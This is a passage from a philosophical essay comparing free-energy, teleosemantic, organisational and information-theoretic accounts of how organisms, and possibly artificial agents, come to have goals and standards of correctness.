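The difference between the control centre and a cell matters for the claim that a system has a standard of its own. Nave argues that we call 400 kilovolts the control centre's goal because the system reliably achieves it and we want it to. If the voltage drops, the centre loses only its supply of electricity, whereas a cell breaks down if its metabolism fails. Accounts based on self-maintenance try to answer whether this precariousness is enough to give the cell goals. But if a system must be precarious to have goals of its own, staying in probable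 states isn't enough.

Van Es and Kirchhoff have tried to add precariousness to the free energy principle. They note that the principle already captures a whole organism's dependence on its environment, because a nonequilibrium steady state requires constant exchange with the surroundings. The dependence of the organism's parts on one another is harder to capture. To model it, they give each process in the organism its own Markov blanket, so that each process mostly senses the activity of the processes that sustain it. If one process stops, those that depend on it receive very surprising sensations and should stop as well, and the failure should spread until the whole organism collapses. This sometimes happens, but organisms often survive the loss of a part, as people do when they lose one kidney, so the model makes them too fragile.

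Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, examines the principle's central claim that a living system must keep showing the same most likely pattern of activity. In her earlier thesis, she argued that organisms survive by changing, and that nobody can state all the possible changes in advance. In the twentieth century, for instance, British blue tits learned to peck through the tops of milk bottles and drink the cream. A biologist listing the typical states of a blue tit before milk bottles existed could not have included this one.

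Defenders can reply by turning to the path-based version of the principle, which allows for change, or by describing the states more generally. For example, a blue tit at a milk bottle is doing something new, but it is also feeding, which blue tits have always done.

The first reply works for changes that happen in every generation. It is less convincing for new behaviour, because a probability distribution over paths needs a set of possible paths, and Nave denies that anyone can specify this set in advance. A defender could say that the set exists even if no biologist can write it down. The second reply avoids this problem but makes the organism's norm depend on how we describe its states. Pecking at a milk bottle is ordinary if we describe it as "feeding" but improbable under another description, so we need a reason to prefer "feeding". The obvious reason is that feeding keeps the bird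 alive, but this uses survival to choose the states that were supposed to define survival.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, propose instead that disorganisation allows an organism to reorganise in ways that nobody could have stated beforehand. Periods of disorder would then help living things persist as well as threaten them. If so, a temporary rise in surprise could be a sign that an organism is developing as it should.

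Nave's point about precariousness is the more secure of the two because it relies on a plain difference between cells and machines. The claim about unforeseeable change depends on whether a sufficiently general description could cover the new behaviour. Either point would be a problem for Hohwy, since his argument begins by analysing existence as a return to the same states, though he acknowledges there may be other concepts of biological existence. In the 2026 book, Hohwy recommends *A Drive to Survive* as a detailed counterpart to his own work. He says criticisms of his general approach have not persuaded him, and he leaves a systematic reply to journal articles.

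### Analysis and explanation

Hohwy says that his account differs from other attempts to explain content because it starts by analysing existence as surprise minimisation, rather than using one to explain the other. This protects the link between them from counterexamples, but it also limits what the link can explain. To explain why a man is a bachelor, we would have to mention his shyness or a broken engagement, not just that he is unmarried. Similarly, if existing just is keeping surprise low, low surprise doesn't explain how a frog manages to exist. A biologist would explain that by describing its skin, liver and tongue.

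Hohwy's further answer is that systems exist by minimising free energy. This could be a real explanation, because free energy includes the error in a system's beliefs as well as its surprise. A system might keep its surprise low without having accurate beliefs. A limpet, for example, survives the waves largely by clamping its hard shell to a rock, and it may not need beliefs about the waves to do so.

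Hohwy's argument needs existence to guarantee that a system minimises free energy, and it needs that minimisation to be a mechanism. If we count the limpet's clamping as free energy minimisation whatever happens inside it, the claim holds for every existing system but doesn't explain how any of them survives. If we instead require the limpet's internal states to move towards the exact posterior, the claim describes a mechanism, but some existing systems might lack it, so existence might not guarantee that a system approximates Bayes' rule.

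Friston's mathematics seems to offer both, because it defines a system's beliefs by the match between its internal states and what is probably outside it. But this makes the limpet's typical beliefs accurate by definition, and it doesn't explain why the limpet's internal states should count as beliefs.

Hohwy could answer that an analysis can be informative even if it isn't a causal explanation. Some philosophers analyse free action as acting on one's own beliefs and desires without hindrance, and neuroscientists can use this analysis to decide which experiments are relevant to free will. He wants the free energy principle to guide theories of perception and action in the same way. He argues that a theory that conforms to the principle will allow for a difference between correct and incorrect inference. He offers this as a pragmatic reason to accept the principle, not as a proof, and allows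 that some other principle might serve equally well.

This is a fair defence of conceptual analysis, so the charge of explaining nothing is too strong. But there is still a problem with using content to explain success. We ordinarily say that a frog caught a fly because it correctly registered where the fly was. If the frog's states count as correct because it keeps itself in existence, and it does so partly by catching flies, the explanation risks being circular.

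Teleosemanticists face a similar risk, because they define content by what made a response succeed. They can reduce it by separating past successes from present ones. Earlier frogs' meals determine what the signal means, and the signal's truth today helps explain today's meal. Hohwy could make the same separation by deriving the frog's model only from states that it or its ancestors visited in the past, so that the frog's history determines what its states mean.

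## Accounts that ground goals in self-maintenance

Deriving the frog's model from its past would bring Hohwy's account closer to teleosemantics. Several philosophers and scientists have looked for a standard of correctness that depends neither on history nor on the claim that to exist is to keep surprise low. They start from what an organism must do to maintain itself. A frog's body breaks down unless the frog eats, and on these accounts that present need makes catching a fly a success.

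### Parts that maintain each other

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, draw on "organisational" theories of function, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed. On these theories, a part's function is what the other parts of the organism depend on it to do, provided it also depends on them. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump blood, and the heart needs the oxygen the lungs supply. No other part needs the heart's thumping noise, so making that noise is not a function.

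The other parts also need blood at a rate that depends on what the animal is doing. This suggests an answer to Hohwy's puzzle about the animal whose heart one day beats much faster than usual. If the animal is running from a dog, its muscles need the extra blood and the heart is working properly, but if the animal is asleep, something has gone wrong. Whether the heart is working properly depends on what the rest of the body needs at that moment, not on how often the heart has beaten at each rate.

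Maël Montévil and Mossio made the idea of mutual dependence more exact with the concept of closure of constraints. A constraint limits or channels a process, as the wall of a container limits where a liquid can flow. A system has closure if each of its constraints depends on at least one other for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other.

In a cell, the membrane is a constraint because it keeps enzymes and raw materials close enough together to react. The enzymes are constraints too, because they speed up some of the many reactions that could take place. Some of these reactions produce the molecules that make up the membrane. If the membrane burst, the enzymes would drift apart, and if the enzymes stopped working, nothing would repair the membrane. The cell still needs energy and matter from outside, so closure doesn't mean it is sealed off.

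On this account, the goal is to maintain the whole network. The way the parts now depend on one another determines this goal, and a part malfunctions when it fails to do what the others need.

Nave uses closure of constraints to say which systems have their own existence as a goal. Other philosophers in the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the way living things sustain themselves, had required only a closed network of precarious processes, each of which enables another. Nave thinks this misses the way an organism's structure and its activity depend on each other. In the water cycle, for example, evaporation makes rain possible and rain makes further evaporation possible, but few people now think that the weather has aims. A river carves the bed that channels it, but the bed can keep its shape for centuries after the river dries up, whereas a cell that stops working loses the structure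 it would need to start again.

Nave argues that a system with closure of constraints is inherently active, because it must keep finding energy to rebuild its own structures. Only such a system, she argues, has its own existence as the goal of its activity. She doesn't expect to persuade people who think that only atoms really exist, or those who think that only humans are agents. According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, she has since suggested that the same idea may be fundamental to understanding brains and minds.

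Organisational theories have more trouble than teleosemantics with parts that have never worked. Suppose a woman's pineal gland has never secreted melatonin. On Millikan's theory, secreting melatonin is still its function. But her body has always maintained itself without melatonin, so it is harder to say that her other organs depend on it. A defender could reply that she sleeps badly, which suggests that something in her body does need melatonin, but this reply works only where the defect causes trouble elsewhere.

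Reproduction is also difficult for these accounts, because a salmon's eggs do nothing to maintain the salmon. A defender could treat parents and offspring as stages of one organisation, which would give the eggs a function. But the goal would then no longer belong to the individual fish. Hohwy would face the same problem if he appealed to the population.

### Anticipations that fail

Self-maintenance could give a frog a goal without determining what the signal in its visual system means, since almost everything a healthy frog does helps maintain it. Mark Bickhard, whose work with Wayne Christensen helped shape the organisational approach, connects goals to content through anticipation. In his view, an internal state represents the world by indicating what the organism could do next and how that interaction would go.

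The frog's signal indicates that snapping in a certain direction would lead to swallowing. This is true only if the world meets certain conditions, such as there being something to swallow, and the signal's content is that these conditions hold. If the frog snaps at a speck of dirt and has to spit it out, the interaction has not gone as anticipated, and the signal was false.

Millikan looks at the occasions when snapping succeeded for earlier frogs, while Bickhard looks at what would happen if this frog snapped now. On Bickhard's account, Davidson's duplicate, Swampman, could therefore have true and false thoughts from the start, as long as his body was ready to act in the usual ways.

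On Bickhard's account, an organism can also detect some of its own errors. A frog can respond to a mouthful of dirt, even though it has no access to its evolutionary history. Bickhard considers this ability essential because an animal that could never register its errors could not learn from them.

Explaining error by failed predictions seemed circular, because predictions have content too. Bickhard can reply that an anticipation need not describe its outcome. The frog's swallowing mechanism is ready to start, and the anticipation fails if the mechanism doesn't get what it needs to continue.

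An anticipation can also be false without being tested. The woman who crosses the road to avoid dogs anticipates being bitten if she approaches one, and she is wrong about most dogs even if she never approaches any. On Bickhard's theory this is an error, even though her average surprise is low.

It is less clear how much of what follows belongs to the anticipated interaction. When a frog swallows a poisonous fly, the interaction has succeeded if it ends with swallowing, but failed if it extends to digestion. This choice is much like the one between "flying insect" and "frog food".

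An appeal to self-maintenance would favour the longer interaction, because the rest of the frog's body needs nourishment, not just something to swallow. But an organism may be unable to detect its mistakes by this standard. Suppose a bacterium's sugar receptors also respond to an artificial sweetener it can't digest, and it swims towards the sweetener until it starves. It might have no internal process that could register the mistake.

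### Information that makes a difference to survival

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure how much of an organism's information about its environment matters for its survival. Any correlation between a system and its environment counts as syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its existence. They set teleosemantics aside because it applies only to things that have undergone selection and depends on the past, whereas they want a definition that would also cover a newly made synthetic organism.

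The measurement has five steps.

1. Choose where the system ends and its environment begins, how probable each combination of their states is at the start, and how long to observe them.
2. Choose a viability function, which gives a number for how far the system still exists at a given time.
3. Let the system and its environment run, and record the system's viability at the end.
4. Go back to the start, scramble some of the correlations between the system and its environment, and run them again.
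5. Find the scrambling that removes the most information without changing the final viability. The information that remains is semantic.

If someone swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as before. Hurricanes moved to other places with a warm ocean and cool air above it would also be much the same an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if someone moved them to unfamiliar forests. The birds' memories therefore have a high value for their viability, whereas any correlations between a rock or hurricane and its surroundings have very little. Measuring this value separates living things from rocks and hurricanes without requiring a system to plan.

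One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples is a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It can eat food up to one step away, so it can eat immediately if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, and confusing these three locations would do it no harm. The optimal scrambling therefore merges them and leaves 1.37 bits, about 60 percent of the total. Scrambling everything would lower the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 for each bit of information it had.

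The semantic content of a system's state is the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after this optimal scrambling. When the agent's target is location 2, the content is that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third each. Disjunctive content was a problem for causal theories, but here it is justified because the differences between the three locations do not affect the agent's survival.

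However, this notion of content leaves little room for misrepresentation. On Millikan's theory, the vervet monkeys' call means "eagle" even if nineteen calls in twenty are false alarms. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the call's content is roughly that there is an eagle with probability 0.05, which is accurate even when the monkeys have mistaken a cloud for an eagle.

Their framework does include information with negative value. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would survive better if someone scrambled its information. The negative value shows that the bacterium uses the information harmfully, but its internal state may still be accurate about where the food is.

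The definition also applies to a distribution of systems rather than to a single system. Scrambling one bird's information means comparing that bird with other birds in other forests, or with other ways its own life might have gone. Someone has to specify which alternatives count and how probable they are. Swampman would have the same difficulty in his first moments.

### Who chooses the measure of survival

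Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They choose the negative entropy of the system's states. Since average surprise is also an entropy, this is close to Hohwy's starting point, but they present it as a useful measure, not as an analysis of existence. They admit that it could miss what matters. Humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a man who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure.

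A more natural measure would be the probability that the system is still in one of the states in which it can maintain itself. But nobody can list those states even for a bacterium. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber those that make a living cell by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of this research, mentions that viability could also be defined as avoiding a "death-like" state from which the system doesn't return.

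The choice of viability measure affects which systems have semantic information. If viability means continuing to operate, the readings that reach the control centre of Britain's electricity grid contain a great deal of semantic information, because the centre would eventually stop working without them. The same readings contain almost none if viability means that the centre's wires and transistors stay intact. Nave's distinction between the centre and a cell would favour the second measure, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

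Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their approach by comparing a viability function with a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes. They argue that a viability function must apply to any physical system, not just to one kind of task, and that an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything else. They also hope that scientists could eventually derive the viability function from a system's own dynamics, which would make the choice of function less arbitrary. But the salmon shows that an organism doesn't always have to keep existing to do what it normally does.

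*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) extends the approach to any living, non-living or technological system, and treats information as semantic if it has causal power over the system's future. This definition is easier to apply widely, but it is further from supplying a norm. A faulty sensor that makes a machine overheat has causal power over the machine's future, but we still need a reason to call overheating a failure.

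### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied the idea to a more realistic simulation in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). Their simulated forager moves across a plane at a constant speed, using up fuel. When food comes within its detection radius, R, the forager heads straight for it, and it collects any food within a smaller radius, r. It dies when its fuel runs out. The researchers used its expected lifetime as the viability function.

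They added noise to the direction in which the forager turned, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Small amounts of noise made almost no difference to how long the forager lived, but beyond a certain level, its expected lifetime fell sharply.

The threshold depends only on geometry. A forager that turns slightly the wrong way will still pass close enough to collect the food, and the largest error that still lets it do so is the angle whose sine is r/R. Suppose it can detect food ten times as far away as it can collect it. This table gives results for food at the edge of its detection range.

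| Largest error in direction | Information about direction | Chance of reaching the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 degrees | 6.6 bits | 100% |
| 5.7 degrees | 5.0 bits | 100% |
| 18 degrees | 3.3 bits | 32% |
| 180 degrees | 0 bits | 3% |

About 5 bits of information are enough for this forager, and more precision makes hardly any difference to its survival. Less precise information still helps, but the forager starts to miss food it has detected. An additional bit extends its lifetime most near the threshold.

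The threshold stayed the same at six different speeds and when the researchers used percentiles of the lifetime distribution instead of the mean. It also held for foragers that wandered at random or varied their speed while searching. Foragers that searched in straight lines lived longest.

How much the information matters also depends on how easy food is to find. The forager began each run with half a tank of fuel. The researchers' formula implies that if it moves at half the speed at which food would become effectively unlimited, it will live on average as long as a full tank would last, even with a useless sensor. As its speed approaches that limit, it becomes almost immortal whether or not its sensor works. The same sensor, guiding the same movements, would then provide no information that the forager needed to survive. This seems right for a measure of the information's value but wrong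 for a theory of its meaning, because a frog in a pond full of flies can still be mistaken about where one of them is.

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined from within the system, unlike a utility function, which someone imposes from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of the viability function fits the simulation better, because Sowinski's team decided that an empty tank means death and that a longer life is better. The simulated forager isn't made of anything that decays, and another programmer could have rewarded it for running out of fuel quickly. Sowinski's team does acknowledge that there is more than one way to define a system's existence.

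### Goals among habits

People and other animals pursue many goals that contribute little to staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama explain these through habits. Each repetition of a habit strengthens the neural and muscular structures that support it. A habit therefore helps to maintain itself, and it weakens without practice.

Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite, because it perpetuates itself whatever this does to its host. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) gives smoking as an example of a self-sustaining habit that may harm the organism. For Barandiaran and Rama, a behavioural identity requires a whole web of habits that support one another, and the ultimate goal is to maintain that web.

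More specific goals connect individual movements to this ultimate goal. Someone at a party might want a ginger ale in a particular glass, partly because she is thirsty and partly because it makes her feel at home. She needs both the drink and the glass. If there is no ginger ale in the fridge, she can try the pantry, a shop or a café. If all fail, she can give up and find another way to feel at ease.

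Barandiaran and Rama think of a goal as an attractor, a condition towards which behaviour tends to move from many starting points. They add requirements about how behaviour starts, continues and stops, because if a goal were whatever a system ends up doing, no system could fail, and the main goal of every organism would be to die.

- The goal must shape the behaviour from its start. Someone who happens to find a banknote in the street was not walking there in order to find it.
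- The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method, as a person does when a road is closed.
- Success and failure must have different consequences. After succeeding, the agent moves on to something else, and after failing it tries again, adjusts its method or gives up in a way that affects what it does next.

A washing machine that repeats the same cycle because of a fault doesn't meet the last requirement. On this view, error is a lack of coordination among the agent's patterns of movement, or between those patterns and its goals.

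Their main example is an experiment that the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An adult shows a toy to an infant of 8 to 12 months and hides it in place A, where the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again.

The mistake is more likely after more trials at A. Infants do much better if they stand up for the search at B instead of sitting, and they don't reliably make the mistake when the task is only to look. Barandiaran and Rama infer that two tendencies conflict. The infant's memory of earlier movements pulls it towards A, while its short-term memory of the hiding pulls it towards B. The infant may look towards B while moving towards A, and Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in this lack of coordination.

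The infant also seems to register that something has gone wrong. In one study, infants looked more at other people immediately after searching in the wrong place. Infants often repeat the mistake over several trials before correcting it, but experimenters have told Barandiaran and Rama that some go straight from A to B.

This is a convincing description of how the mistake happens, but it is less clear that a lack of coordination is what makes it a mistake. If the infant looked at A, crawled to A and reached for A in perfect coordination, it would still be searching in the wrong place. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that its movements would be out of step with its goal of getting the toy. But the habit of reaching for A has its own goal, which is to repeat itself, and the reach succeeded by that standard.

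They would give priority to the toy because that goal has more connections to the rest of the infant's behaviour. Yet missing a toy once doesn't endanger the whole web of habits, just as one bad inference at dusk doesn't threaten an animal's existence. They also mention evidence that repeating earlier movements in this way helps infants develop flexible behaviour later. The same reach could then be a failure as a search for the toy and a success as a step in the infant's development.

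Barandiaran and Rama distinguish pursuing goals from being able to reorganise them. An agent that can reorganise its goals can commit to one, drop another and change its priorities. They think an infant that keeps reaching for A shows a limit to this ability. Reorganising goals is closer to working out one's own goals than anything the frog does. But the standard for doing it well is still the upkeep of the agent's web of habits, which the agent did not choose.

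### Artificial agents

If goals depend on self-maintenance, a machine that doesn't have to maintain itself should have no goals of its own. Barandiaran and Rama accept this for ordinary artefacts, whose purposes come from designers or users. A robot may stop when it has finished a task, but it is indifferent to whether it succeeded.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese ask how engineers could build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Drawing on earlier work by Froese and Tom Ziemke, they say the agent should produce and sustain itself under precarious conditions, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to avoid states that would destroy it.

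Engineers have found it hard to build machines that physically produce themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore suggested robots that acquire self-sustaining habits instead of a metabolism. Such a robot's patterns of movement would fade unless it kept performing them, and situations would be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped sustain those patterns.

Kiverstein and colleagues argue that active inference could provide the mathematics for grounding goals in self-maintenance. They distinguish systems that we can merely describe as inferring something, such as two pendulums that come to swing in step, from systems that choose actions by each action's expected free energy. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to move towards food as an example of the second kind. It moved forward when it expected to find what it preferred, and tumbled to a new direction when that would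 teach it more. It used changes in its free energy as feedback on how well it was doing.

They offer this as a proof of concept for self-sustaining behaviour, not for biological self-production, and they say the formal models they have in mind have yet to be built. The simulated bacterium regulates its behaviour, but it doesn't need food. If it never found any, its preferences would go unmet but its program would stay intact.

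A robot with habits is a harder case, and the accounts disagree about it. Its habits would be precarious even if its metal and wiring were not. Barandiaran and Rama's theory gives some reason to think that a rich enough web of habits would give it norms. On Nave's criterion, it would not have its own existence as a goal, because its body would survive losing all its habits. Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, restricts agency to living organisms from the outset, partly because his theory relies on an agent's conscious experience of gain or loss. He also says that the need to resist disorder doesn't produce norms by itself, so he adds an internal process by which the agent weighs gains and losses.

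Hohwy leaves open whether artificial systems that run active inference algorithms have norms. He explains in a note that such systems don't obviously organise themselves, and that one that only emulates inference may not really be supervising itself. But he allows that some might have genuine norms, in which case they would count as self-organising. This reverses the order of his main argument, which derives norms from existence. If running the right algorithm were enough for norms, the simulated bacterium might have them without having anything to maintain.

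A machine that had to find energy and materials to rebuild its own decaying parts would avoid this difficulty. It would meet Nave's criterion despite having a designer, and scrambling what it registered about its surroundings would make it less likely to survive. Its designer might have chosen its first preferences, but the machine would have needs that did not depend on what the designer wanted.
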